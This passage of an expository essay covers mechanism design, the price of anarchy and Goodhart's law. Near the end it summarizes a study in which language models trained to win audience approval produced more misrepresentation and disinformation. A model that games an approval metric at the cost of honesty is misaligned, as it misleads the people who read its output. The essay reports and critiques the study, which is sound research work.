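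Maskin's solution is a small game in which Alice picks a row of a table, Bob picks a column, and the cell determines the fuel. This is equivalent to asking them the same question but changing what happens when their answers conflict. They get coal if Alice answers "present" and Bob answers "future", and nuclear power if their answers are the other way around.

Suppose the present matters more. Bob does best by saying so whatever Alice answers, since he prefers oil to coal and nuclear to gas. Alice then gets oil if she tells the truth and nuclear, her last choice, if she lies, so both tell the truth and get oil. When the future matters more, Alice does best by telling the truth whatever Bob answers, Bob's best reply is to tell the truth too, and they get gas. The authority reaches its goal in both cases, although neither consumer cares about that goal.

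Restating a game as a set of questions in this way works much more generally, a result economists call the revelation principle. If a mechanism has an equilibrium in which each agent acts on its private information, the rule-setter can instead ask the agents to report that information and then make their equilibrium moves for them. An agent that could gain by lying in this new mechanism could have gained by making a different move in the old one, which is impossible in equilibrium. So honest reporting is an equilibrium of the new mechanism and leads to the same outcome.

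A designer can therefore limit the search to mechanisms that ask for information and reward honest answers. If none of those achieves a goal, no mechanism does. Economists prove many impossibility theorems this way.

The principle doesn't guarantee that a good mechanism exists, or that agents will end up in the honest equilibrium, since there may be others. The Nobel Prize's *Asymmetric information and economic institutions* (2007) gives the example of double auctions, where buyers and sellers both submit bids. These tend to have many equilibria, some with very little trade. The two sellers facing an expected penalty of 0.75 had the same problem, since it was an equilibrium for both to be honest and also for both to keep gaming. Maskin's work in the 1970s started a branch of the theory that looks for rules under which every equilibrium is good, as in the energy game.

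### Rules without an auctioneer

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing a harmful activity by the amount of damage it does to others. This is a simpler remedy because nobody has to collect reports and compute payments. On Hardin's pasture, each extra cow does 1.8 of damage to the other nine herdsmen. With a tax of 1.8 per cow, a herdsman who adds one gains 1, bears 0.2 of the damage and pays 1.8. He would end up 1 worse off, so he doesn't add the cow.

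Alexander's lake shows why such a tax can be better than a ban. Each polluting farm costs the other 999 farms a total of $999 a month, so the tax is set at that amount. A farm whose filter costs $300 a month will use it. A farm whose filter costs $5,000 a month will pay the tax and pollute, which is the better result for all the farms combined because the filter would cost more than the damage it prevents. The tax office can set the tax without knowing what any farm's filter costs.

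The office does need to know how much damage the pollution does, though. This is the main difference from VCG, which calculates the harm from the agents' own reports. If the office thought pollution did only $200 of damage, every farm would pay the tax and switch off its filter.

Pigou's idea also helps show where unregulated markets are likely to fail. According to Maskin, economists broadly agree that markets are the best mechanism when there are many buyers and sellers and no significant externalities, meaning effects on others that prices leave out. If either condition fails, another mechanism can generally improve on the market. The fish farms and the herdsmen both involve significant externalities.

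Repeated play can sustain cooperation with even less added structure. The grim strategy, under which each seller stays honest until the other cheats, is one case of the folk theorem. Under this theorem, if a game repeats indefinitely and the players care enough about later rounds, a Nash equilibrium can support any average payoffs the players could jointly produce, as long as each player gets more than it could secure against the most hostile play by the others. The threat of that hostile play deters players from deviating.

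In the game with the star rating, a seller can always secure 2 per round by gaming. Permanent honesty gives both sellers 3, so it can last. An arrangement in which B is always honest and A games every third round can also last. A then averages about 3.33 and B about 2.33, which B accepts because the alternative is 2. Both sellers gaming forever is also an equilibrium.

The folk theorem is a weak argument for the optimists. It shows that cooperation can last without a rule-setter if the players notice cheating, but it doesn't predict that they will cooperate, and it shows equally well that cartels can last.

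### Ostrom's reply to Hardin

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom spent much of her career studying whether real communities solve these problems. *Governing the Commons* (1990) describes communities that kept pastures, forests and irrigation systems productive for generations, sometimes for centuries, without putting them under government control or in private hands. Hardin's own remedy for the commons was "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", and many readers had concluded that a shared resource had to be under one or the other.

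In Törbel, a village in the Swiss Alps, a rule from 1517 barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared pasture than they could feed through the winter. Villagers were still enforcing it more than four centuries later. The rule limited the herd without anyone having to calculate how much grazing the pasture could stand, and neighbors could easily check whether someone was following it. The official who fined violators kept half the money, which gave him a reason to look for them.

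In irrigation systems where farmers take water in turns, as in parts of eastern Spain, the next farmer in line is usually waiting nearby and will notice if the current one takes too long. Monitoring requires almost no effort because the rules put the person with the strongest reason to watch close enough to do so.

Ostrom identified eight design principles that the lasting systems tended to share:

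- It is clear who may use the resource and where its boundaries lie.
- The rules suit local conditions, and people's duties are in proportion to their benefits.
- Most of those who live under the rules can help to change them.
- The monitors are users themselves or answer to the users.
- Penalties start small and rise with repeated or serious violations.
- Users have a quick and cheap way to settle disputes.
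- Outside governments respect the users' right to organize.
- Larger systems consist of smaller ones nested inside them.

These principles fill in much of what the folk theorem leaves out. Monitoring makes cheating visible, and graduated penalties avoid the weakness of the grim strategy, under which a single violation or mistake ends cooperation permanently.

Ostrom's cases refute the claim that the users of a commons can never rescue themselves. They provide less evidence of how often users succeed, because Ostrom chose many of the cases for their longevity. The book also covers failures, including Turkish fisheries where most of the principles were missing, but a small set of chosen cases can't show how much each principle contributes. The groups were also fairly small, from about 50 to 15,000 people, and depended heavily on the resource. Companies that can take their profits and leave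 have less reason to protect a shared resource.

All of this fits Hardin's later correction about "unmanaged" commons. What Ostrom adds is that the managers can be the herdsmen themselves.

### What the results depend on

The theorems about auctions and VCG have been proved, so disputing their relevance means disputing their assumptions. Four assumptions matter most.

The rule-setter has to know the general form of the agents' preferences, even if it doesn't know the exact values. VCG assumes that an agent's payoff is the value of the outcome minus the payment. This assumption fails if, for example, A values the item at 10 but has only 5 to spend. If A bid 10 honestly, it would beat B's bid of 7 and owe 7, which it can't pay. So A bids 5, and the item goes to B.

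The proof also fails if bidders care about each other's results. If B is A's business rival and wants A to be short of money, B can bid 9 and make A pay 9 instead of 7. This qualifies the earlier point about selection, because a bidder who survives by doing better than its rivals may benefit from hurting them. With AI agents, we may not even know what form their preferences take.

Payments and outcomes also have to be enforceable. Hurwicz (2007), in *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, argues that a Nash equilibrium does not enforce itself, contrary to a common claim. In equilibrium no agent gains by switching to another *legal* strategy, but a winning bidder might gain by refusing to pay, and a polluter by bribing the inspector. Hurwicz calls the game that includes such moves the "true game". A mechanism works only if, in the true game, following the rules is more attractive than breaking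 them. Hurwicz cites Prohibition in the United States as a failure, and it did not meet this condition.

Side deals are another weakness, and Vickrey explicitly assumed them away. If A pays B 1 to stay out of the auction, the price falls from 7 to 4. A gains 2 after paying the bribe, B gains 1, and the seller loses 3. A still gets the item here, but collusion can also give goods to bidders who value them less. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, imagine a VCG auction of two broadcasting licenses. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair, and two others would pay $0.5 billion for one license each. If everyone bids honestly, the large bidder wins both. But if the small bidders each bid $2 billion, they both win and pay nothing, because removing either one would not raise the total of the others' winning bids. Welfare falls from $2 billion to $1 billion. A single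 bidder using two false names could do the same.

Finally, the rule-setter has to follow its own rules. After opening the bids of 10, 7 and 4, a dishonest seller could invent a bid of 9.9 and charge A that much, and A could not tell. *Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) quotes a Connecticut auctioneer who admitted to exploiting the mailed bids of an elderly customer who trusted the firm. *Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) calls an auction credible if the auctioneer has no incentive to break the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. An ordinary sealed-bid auction is credible because winners know their own bids. An open auction with rising bids can also be credible, and it keeps honest bidding safe. But *An Auction Trilemma* reports that no auction that maximizes the seller's revenue and charges only the winner can be all three of sealed-bid, credible and proof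 against strategic bidding.

Vickrey saw part of this problem in 1961 and suggested giving all bids to a trustworthy third party, who would certify them and pass them on together. That raises the question of who watches the third party, and then who watches the watcher. Hurwicz argues that this chain doesn't have to be endless. Voters can remove officials who tolerate corruption, some judges are honest because they want to be, and three guards can watch each other in a circle. The circle works only if we also assume that the guards make no side deals with each other.

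Even a rule-setter who never cheats may have different goals from everyone else. Maskin notes that the seller often chooses the format of an auction, and according to the Nobel Prize's account, we should expect institutions to reflect their designers' interests. A seller who guesses that somebody will pay 9 can set a minimum price of 9. A values the item at 10, so the seller earns 9 instead of 7 and nothing is wasted. If A had valued it at 8, the item would have gone unsold, even though all three bidders wanted it and the seller had no use for it.

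## The intermediate view: some loss is unavoidable, and the rules decide how much

A seller who leaves an item unsold to raise the price causes a loss that a seller with better motives would avoid. Other losses remain even when the rule-setter is honest and wants only the highest total welfare. Theorems in mechanism design prove this for every possible set of rules under stated assumptions, so within those assumptions failure is inevitable in the strong sense. But the theorems show only that some loss is unavoidable, not whether it is closer to 1% or 80%.

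### Voting without payments

Manheim's claim that coordination is impossible in general relied on a theorem that Gibbard proved in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973) and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently. The theorem covers rules that pick one winner from a finite list of at least three options. Suppose voters may rank the options in any strict order, every option wins under some set of ballots, and chance plays no part. Then the only rule under which no voter can ever gain from a false ballot is dictatorship, where one fixed voter's favorite always wins.

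For example, suppose three voters favor A, three favor B, and one favors C but likes B second best. If the candidate with the most votes wins and ties go to A, then A wins. The supporter of C can elect B by pretending to favor B.

Dropping any of the theorem's assumptions may make it possible to prevent strategic voting. Endriss (2023), in *Strategic Manipulation in Voting*, notes that the theorem doesn't cover random rules or votes between two options. A rule that draws one ballot at random and elects that voter's favorite gives nobody a reason to lie, but an option that 99 of 100 voters oppose can then win one time in a hundred.

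It also helps if preferences have some structure. Suppose three towns share a reservoir and want its level at 2, 5 and 9 meters, and each prefers levels closer to its own ideal. If the rule takes the average of their reports, honest reports give 5.33 meters, and the town that wants 9 can get it by reporting 20. If the rule takes the median, the level is 5 and exaggeration doesn't move it. Novikov credits Hervé Moulin with working out which rules of this kind give no one a reason to lie. The median also minimizes the towns' combined distance from their ideals, so by that measure they lose nothing by choosing a rule that keeps reports honest.

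### Truth, efficiency and a balanced budget

Payments offer another way out of the voting theorem, as VCG shows, but VCG payments generally don't sum to zero. In the 1970s, Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont studied settings where each agent's payoff is its value for the chosen option minus its payment, and where agents may value the options in any way. They showed that no mechanism can then make honesty a dominant strategy, always choose the option with the highest total value, and have payments that sum to zero. *Designing efficient and incentive compatible mechanisms is almost impossible in quasi-linear environments* breaks the result into two steps: only mechanisms of the VCG family are truthful and efficient in these settings, and none of them balances its budget.

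*Efficiency and Budget Balance in General Quasi-linear Domains* (Nath and Sandholm, 2016) shows that a deterministic mechanism that is truthful and neutral between the options can balance its budget only if its decision ignores at least one agent's report. Because this agent, called a "sink", cannot affect the decision, the mechanism can safely give it the money that the others pay.

The fish farms' treatment plant is worth 50 to North and 20 to East, while South would lose 40. If East or South is the sink, the other two farms still approve the plant. If North is the sink, East and South reject it, and the group loses the plant's net benefit of 30. Ignoring one agent matters less in a large group. Nath and Sandholm find that the worst-case loss per agent falls in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of agents.

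The alternative is to keep the decision efficient and return as much of the money as possible. Suppose the three bidders who value an item at 10, 7 and 4 own it jointly, so there is no seller to keep the winner's payment of 7. Under the approach in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, each owner receives a third of the lowest price possible given the other two bids. The owner who bid 4 gets a third of 7, and the others each get a third of 4. The refunds total 5 of the 7, so the owners end up with 8 of a possible 10. No refund depends on the recipient's own bid, so the refunds give no one a reason to lie.

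Public projects, such as a bridge that everyone can use, are harder. For unrestricted values, the best previous guarantee approached only half of the attainable welfare as the group grew. Guo (2026), in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision*, constructed a truthful and efficient mechanism that never runs a deficit and whose guarantee approaches all of it. However, the remaining loss shrinks only as fast as 1/log log *n*, and log log *n* is about 3 for a billion agents, so the mechanism doesn't guarantee much for a group of realistic size.

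A designer can also settle for making honesty a Nash equilibrium instead of a dominant strategy. A mechanism can then be both efficient and balanced if everyone knows how likely the others' possible values are. But Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) point out in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that some agents may expect to lose by taking part. Those agents will refuse if they can.

### One buyer and one seller

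Myerson and Satterthwaite studied the simplest case of voluntary exchange. A seller owns an object that a buyer may want, and each knows only its own value for it. The theorem assumes that the two values are independent, that each can fall anywhere in some interval, and that the intervals overlap. No mechanism can then meet all four of these conditions:

- Honesty is an equilibrium.
- Neither trader expects to lose by taking part.
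- No outsider contributes money.
- The object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.

Suppose both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Let *g* be the buyer's value minus the seller's, which is the gain if they trade. Positive gaps have probability density 1 − *g*, so if trade happens whenever the gap is at least *k*, the expected gain is

∫ *g*(1 − *g*) d*g* from *k* to 1 = 1/6 − *k*²/2 + *k*³/3

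With *k* = 0, every worthwhile trade happens and the expected gain is 1/6. But Myerson and Satterthwaite show that in any feasible mechanism for this case, the average gap among completed trades must be at least 1/2. The average gap under a cutoff of *k* is (1 + 2*k*)/3, which is only 1/3 when *k* = 0. Raising *k* to 1/4 brings the average gap to 1/2 and lowers the expected gain to 9/64, or about 84% of the maximum. Nearly half of the worthwhile trades don't happen, but they are the ones with the smallest gains.

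A simple bargaining game achieves this. Each trader names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the seller's value is 0.4 and the buyer's is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48. They don't trade, and they miss a joint gain of 0.2 because the seller asked for more than its value and the buyer offered less.

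Other rules do worse in the same setting:

| Rule | When they trade | Expected gain | Share of maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficient trade with a subsidy | The buyer's value is higher | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best rule without a subsidy | The gap is at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
| Fixed price of 1/2 | The seller's value is below 1/2 and the buyer's is above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker maximizing its own profit | The gap is at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

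The theorem accounts for the first 16 points of loss. The broker's goals account for another 34, and the broker also keeps half of the gains that remain. The fixed price loses 9 points more than the best rule, but it makes honesty a dominant strategy, so the traders don't need to know anything about each other.

Restoring full efficiency would take an outside subsidy averaging at least 1/6, which is as much as all the trades are worth. The theorem can also fail when values are discrete. If the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade. With many buyers and sellers, a design by Preston McAfee keeps bidding truthful and avoids a deficit by giving up at most the least valuable trade.

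Uniform values might be an unusually favorable case. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient*, proved that the best feasible mechanism captures at least half of the full gains for every pair of independent distributions, and that for some pairs the share is arbitrarily close to half. Before this, researchers knew only that the worst-case share was between 0.317 and 0.736. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) finds the same constant for markets that match buyers with sellers. The guarantee assumes that the rule-setter knows the distributions, and Liu and colleagues warn that the best mechanisms are often complicated and sensitive to errors about the distributions.

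### Sharing what a team produces

Larger numbers help with public decisions and with trade, but they can make teamwork worse. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, considered a team whose members can observe the total output but not each other's effort. He proved that no rule that always divides the whole output among the members can make efficient effort a Nash equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the team has at least two members, that output rises smoothly with everyone's effort but not at an increasing rate, that costs of effort rise at a constant or increasing rate, and that everyone works in the efficient outcome.

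Suppose one member of a ten-person team slacks off slightly and output falls by 1. At the efficient level of effort, the last unit of output costs exactly 1 to produce, so the slacker saves about 1. Deterring this requires cutting the slacker's pay by at least 1. Nobody knows who slacked, so the rule has to cut everyone's pay by that much. Total pay would have to fall by at least 10, but there is only 1 less to share.

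Suppose a team's output is the sum of its members' efforts, and an effort of *a* costs a member *a*²/2. The efficient effort is 1 each. If *n* members split the output equally, each receives only 1/*n* of what it adds, so each chooses an effort of 1/*n*. The team then achieves (2*n* − 1)/*n*² of the attainable surplus, which is 75% for two members and 19% for ten.

A team can avoid this problem by not sharing out all of its output. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, gives a rule that pays each member a fixed amount if output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise. For example, a team of two could pay each member 0.9 if total output reaches 2. Working costs each member 0.5, so neither wants to slack off if the other is working.

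Somebody outside the team has to keep the rest, which Holmstrom sees as a reason for firms to have owners who are not workers. But an owner who keeps everything when the team falls short may want the team to fail. In this example, the owner normally keeps 0.2. If one member cuts its effort to 0.9, output is 1.9 and the owner keeps all of it, which is enough to pay that member a bribe of 1 for slacking off. Nobody working is also an equilibrium, because reaching the target alone would cost 2. If the rule-setter can observe each member's effort, it can pay for effort directly, and the theorem no longer applies.

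### The price of anarchy

No rule can prevent some of these losses, while others come from a poor choice of rule. Computer scientists measure how much welfare is lost when agents choose for themselves under given rules with the price of anarchy. This is the best attainable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, so a value of 1 means no loss. For the two sellers with the star rating, it is 6/4, or 1.5, if only the sellers' welfare counts. A large enough expected penalty brings it down to 1. When agents have costs instead of earnings, Roughgarden (2015), in *Intrinsic Robustness of the Price of Anarchy*, divides the cost of the worst equilibrium by the lowest attainable cost.

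The standard example goes back to Pigou. Many drivers travel between two towns connected by two roads. The wide road always takes 1 hour. The narrow road takes *x* hours, where *x* is the share of drivers who use it. The narrow road is never slower, so everyone takes it, and the average trip lasts 1 hour. If the drivers split evenly, half would take 1 hour and half would take 1/2 hour, for an average of 3/4 hour. No other split does better, since the average is 1 − *x* + *x*², which is lowest at *x* = 1/2. The price of anarchy is therefore 4/3.

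A toll worth half an hour on the narrow road restores the optimum. A driver's time plus toll on that road is then *x* + 1/2 hours, which equals the wide road's one hour when half the drivers use each road. The drivers are no better off until the toll money is used, because those on the wide road still spend an hour and those on the narrow road spend half an hour plus the toll. The whole gain of 1/4 is in the toll receipts, so who benefits depends on what the rule-setter does with the money.

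Roughgarden's 2016 lecture on the price of anarchy includes a theorem that it is at most 4/3 in any network where travel times rise linearly with traffic and each driver is a negligible part of the total. A planner who can't collect tolls at least knows that selfish driving in such a network adds no more than a third to the minimum possible total travel time.

### Agents that are still learning

A bound on equilibria is of little use if the agents never reach one. Roughgarden addresses this with "smoothness", a property of games that lets a proof rely very little on equilibrium. Let *C* be the agents' current total cost and *C*\* the lowest attainable total. For each agent, consider the cost it would face if it alone switched to its part in the optimal plan. The game is (λ, μ)-smooth if, whatever the agents are currently doing, these costs add up to at most λ*C*\* + μ*C*.

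In a Nash equilibrium no agent gains by switching, so *C* is no larger than the sum. Therefore *C* ≤ λ*C*\* + μ*C*, and if μ is below 1, *C* is at most λ/(1 − μ) times *C*\*.

On Pigou's roads, the optimal plan sends half the drivers down each road. A single driver's switch doesn't change the travel times, so the sum is 1/2 + *x*/2. This never exceeds *C*\* + *C*/4, because the difference is (1 − *x*)(2 − *x*)/4, which can't be negative. So λ is 1, μ is 1/4, and the bound is again 4/3.

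The proof uses equilibrium only to show that agents wouldn't gain by switching to one particular fixed choice. Learning agents can meet this condition on average without their choices ever settling. An agent's regret is how much better it would have done, in hindsight, by sticking to some fixed choice, and several simple learning algorithms guarantee that average regret shrinks toward zero. If every driver uses one of these algorithms, the average daily cost obeys the same bound in the long run, even if traffic keeps swinging between the roads.

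The bound also weakens gradually when agents make mistakes. With a finite number of drivers, each large enough to affect traffic, Roughgarden uses λ = 5/3 and μ = 1/3, which gives a bound of 2.5. If each driver's cost can be up to 10% higher than that of their best alternative, the bound rises to about 2.9. These are worst cases, but a guarantee that traffic is at most 2.5 times as slow as necessary still allows large losses.

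Some games have no such bound. When agents build a network by choosing their own links, switching one agent to the links it would have in the best overall network can cut the network in two, which many models count as an infinite loss. By contrast, when several goods are sold at once in separate second-price auctions, equilibria achieve at least half of the best possible welfare, provided that bidders don't overbid and that extra goods add no more value than earlier ones. Researchers have proved related bounds for autobidders, the software that bids for advertisers.

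### Collusion and false identities

Nash equilibrium, regret, and the proof that honesty is best under VCG all concern agents that change their behavior one at a time. But two agents who lie together can lower each other's payments, as the small bidders did in Ausubel and Milgrom's license auction.

The same trick can push through a harmful project. Suppose the treatment plant is still worth 50 to North and 20 to East, but South would now lose 100. Building it would leave the group 30 worse off. If North alone claims a value of 110, the plant goes ahead, but North has to pay 80 for something worth 50 to it. If North and East both claim 110, each claim is enough to outweigh South's loss without the other, so neither pays anything. Together they gain 70, and South loses 100.

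North can also pay nothing without East's help, by registering a second farm under another name and reporting 110 for each. Preventing this requires checking identities, which no payment formula can do. An agreement with East is harder to prevent because both farms are real. How often bidders collude in practice is an empirical question.

Some rules resist collusion. Novikov describes Mikhail Goubko's result that a rule-setter who can observe every agent's actions can base payments on all of them so that no coalition gains by departing from the plan. If the rule-setter sees only the total, a coalition can shift work among its members without detection.

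### Harms the bound leaves out

The price of anarchy also depends on which costs the model includes. Suppose the narrow road runs past houses, and each driver who uses it does as much harm to the residents as an hour's delay. The average cost per driver, including this harm, is 1 − *x* + *x*² + *x*, or 1 + *x*². It is lowest, at 1, when everyone takes the wide road. Without a toll, everyone takes the narrow road and the cost is 2, twice the optimum. The bound of 4/3 still holds for travel times, but it doesn't cover the residents' losses. A toll of 1/2, which was ideal for the drivers, leaves the cost at 1.25, and reaching the optimum requires a toll of 1.

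## Can a metric stay informative when rivals compete on it?

A planner who sets a toll can measure the traffic. Many rule-setters want something they can't measure, such as good products or capable AI systems, so they reward a proxy for it. The economist Charles Goodhart pointed out the danger of this in monetary policy, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later summed it up: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This saying, known as Goodhart's law, doesn't specify how bad the measure becomes. It may be slightly less useful than before or worse than no measure at all.

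### When a higher score stops meaning higher quality

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, write a score as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the goal and *ξ* is the error. They assume that *ξ* is independent of *G*. What happens to *G* among the candidates with the highest *M* then depends mostly on how common very large errors are.

Suppose a marketplace has 1,000 sellers whose true quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10. Each seller's score equals its quality, except that a glitch adds 100 points to ten sellers at random. If the marketplace promotes the 100 sellers with the highest scores, it gets those ten, whose average quality is about 5, and the 90 best of the rest, whose average is about 9.5. The average for all 100 is 9.1. If it promotes only the top ten, it gets only the sellers affected by the glitch, and their average quality of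 about 5 is no better than choosing at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove similar results for standard distributions. When both quality and errors follow a bell curve, stricter selection keeps raising quality. The score eventually becomes useless for ranking those at the top, but extremely slowly. When quality has a ceiling and errors follow an exponential distribution, quality reaches a plateau, after which stricter selection neither helps nor harms. If errors instead follow a power law, under which enormous errors are rare but not negligible, quality rises and then falls back to what random selection would give. This decline does not occur if quality has a sufficiently thicker tail than the errors, because the highest scores then mostly belong to exceptional candidates.

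A score that correlates highly with the goal can still mislead when only the top scorers are selected. When the score's errors are thick-tailed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang warn against selecting a smaller fraction of candidates than about √(1/*ρ*² − 1), where *ρ* is the correlation. If *ρ* is 0.99, that means keeping at least the top 14%. Safely selecting only the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. With bell-curve errors, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to select roughly one candidate in 50 billion.

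They also simulated 100,000 recommendation algorithms and scored them with a measure that underestimated how much the recommended content would change a user's tastes. The measure had a 0.8 correlation with the user's satisfaction. But the algorithm that did best on the measure scored only 986 on satisfaction, while the most satisfying one scored 56,539.

Errors often aren't independent of quality. Low-quality products seem to have been behind most of the fake reviews on Amazon, for example. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the independence assumption. Let *a* be the variance of quality, *b* the variance of the errors and *c* their covariance, and suppose that all of them follow bell curves centered on zero. Among candidates who score above a high threshold *m*, average quality is then about

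*m* × (*a* + *c*)/(*a* + *b* + 2*c*)

If *a* is 1, *b* is 0.25 and *c* is 0, this is 0.8*m*, so a higher threshold still finds better candidates. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case "benign", and it holds whenever quality varies more than the errors do. But if bad sellers cheat a lot, the errors can vary more than quality does. If *a* is still 1 but *b* is 4 and *c* is −1.5, the formula gives −0.25*m*, and the sellers with the highest scores are worse than average.

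In all of these models, the errors exist regardless of what the agents do, but competing agents also create errors. Once sellers learn that a glitch is worth 100 points, they will look for ways to trigger it, so past data may not show how large the errors will be after the score starts to matter. A rule-setter can change how much agents gain from creating them.

### Scores that reward real effort

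The obvious response to a poor proxy is to put less weight on it. Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why this can be right even when the proxy measures its task accurately. If a teacher's pay depends heavily on test scores, the teacher will shift effort from work the test misses, such as encouraging curiosity, to the material it covers. When the unmeasured work matters enough, a fixed salary may be better than a bonus.

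Sometimes a rule-setter can instead combine several flawed measures into a good one. *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2018) gives the example of a student graded on a test and homework. Suppose an hour of studying adds 2 points to each mark, an hour of cheating adds 3 points to the test alone, and an hour of copying adds 3 points to the homework alone. If only the test counts, cheating is better than studying. If the two count equally, an hour of studying adds 2 points to the average, while an hour of cheating or copying adds 1.5. Studying is the best choice as long as the test counts for between a third and two-thirds of the grade, even though it isn't the fastest way to raise either mark.

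This stops working if cheating is too easy. Suppose an hour of cheating or copying added 5 points. A student could then replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same marks and have 12 minutes left over. No grading rule that rewards higher marks could then make studying the best choice. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this kind of substitution is the only obstacle in their model, and that when it is impossible, a weighted sum of the marks is enough to make studying the best choice.

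Their other example is closer to the two sellers with the star rating. A restaurant can pay for fake reviews or fake visits, but better food brings in both good reviews and visitors, so a review site may do well to count both. The model has only one agent, though, and the rule-setter has to know how easy each kind of cheating is. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) describes an extension with several rounds, in which real improvements last but the agent has to repeat any gaming each round. This lets the rule-setter encourage a wider range of good behavior.

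A score may still contain information when gaming can't be prevented. If every seller added 10 fake points, the marketplace could subtract 10 from each score and lose no information. But some sellers are better at gaming than others, so a high score could reflect either quality or skill at gaming. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyzes how much weight to give such a score. In a simple case of its model, a seller's score is *q* + *wg*, where *q* is the seller's quality, *g* is its skill at gaming and *w* is the weight the marketplace puts on the score. Sellers game more when the weight is higher because gaming is more rewarding. If *q* and *g* are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, and the marketplace estimates quality as *w* times the score, its average squared error is (1 − *w*)² + *w*⁴.

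| Weight on the score | How the marketplace arrives at it | Average squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | It ignores the score | 1.00 |
| 0.59 | It commits to the best weight in advance | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | It keeps refitting the weight to new data | 0.32 |
| 1 | It assumes that nobody will game | 1.00 |

Taking the score at face value is as bad as ignoring it. Refitting removes most of the error, but the marketplace does better by giving the score less weight than the data seem to justify. That lower weight is hard to maintain because, at 0.59, sellers game so little that a statistician looking at the new data would recommend raising it to 0.74. If the marketplace follows that advice, gaming increases again, and repeated refitting leads to a weight of 0.68.

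Competition among rule-setters makes this commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that gives credit scores less weight than the data justify puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks, even though lending decisions would be more accurate if every bank did the same. John and colleagues' theory of proxy failure expected rivalry between rule-setters to eliminate bad measures. Here rivalry helps preserve them, and the remedy is either government intervention or an agreement among the banks.

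### Training language models to please an audience

An agent can game a metric without setting out to deceive. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested whether training language models to be popular makes them less honest. They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Each task had 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

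OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 personas. For each item, a model wrote two messages and the personas chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the message most personas preferred, a method called rejection fine-tuning. In a second version, which they call text feedback, they also trained the model to predict the personas' comments on the messages.

The trained models usually became more popular. Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5% of head-to-head contests with its original version on social media, but only 50.5% in sales. El and Zou then had another model, GPT-4o, check the messages for five kinds of harm. The table shows the percentage of messages it flagged.

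| Harm | Qwen: original | Qwen: fine-tuned | Qwen: text feedback | Llama: original | Llama: fine-tuned | Llama: text feedback |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresentation (sales) | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Disinformation (elections) | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Populism (elections) | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |
| Disinformation (social media) | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
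| Unsafe encouragement (social media) | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |

Nine of the ten combinations of model and harm got worse under both training methods, even though El and Zou had instructed the models to stay truthful. This fits the earlier finding by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues that a written ban did little to stop collusion. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts. With text feedback, it fell from 7.78% to 5.53% even though the posts became more popular, so pleasing the audience doesn't always conflict with telling the truth.

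The increases look much larger in relative terms. The 188.6% increase in social media disinformation reported in the abstract is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79%. Misrepresentation in Qwen's sales pitches rose by 57% under rejection fine-tuning, but that was only half a percentage point, and its sales hardly changed. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with a 22.3% increase in disinformation, but the first figure is for Llama and the second is for Qwen.

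Some of the flagged messages were also minor offenses. For example, one post gave a bombing's death toll as 80 when the article's figure was 78 or more. In a check of 100 messages, GPT-4o's labels mostly matched human judgments, though less so for unsafe encouragement.

Each model in El and Zou's study learned from an audience's choices between two of its own messages. A monopolist could collect the same kind of data by showing its customers two drafts of an advertisement. El and Zou present the results as an effect of competition, but the study shows what can happen when a developer optimizes for approval, and doesn't separate this from the effect of having rivals. Competition might still matter by giving developers a stronger reason to train this way.

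The personas also saw only the messages, so they couldn't check a claim against the product description or the article. El and Zou acknowledge that real people could penalize fabrications, but they didn't test a penalty for deception, such as discarding every flagged message before training. The results are evidence that harm can grow under default rules, but they don't show how much of it a simple rule would remove. They ran into one rule by accident when they tried to fine-tune GPT-4o-mini on the election task and OpenAI's system rejected the job because of its political content.

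### Luck and copies on AI leaderboards

AI developers compete on public leaderboards. One of the most influential is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each AI model.

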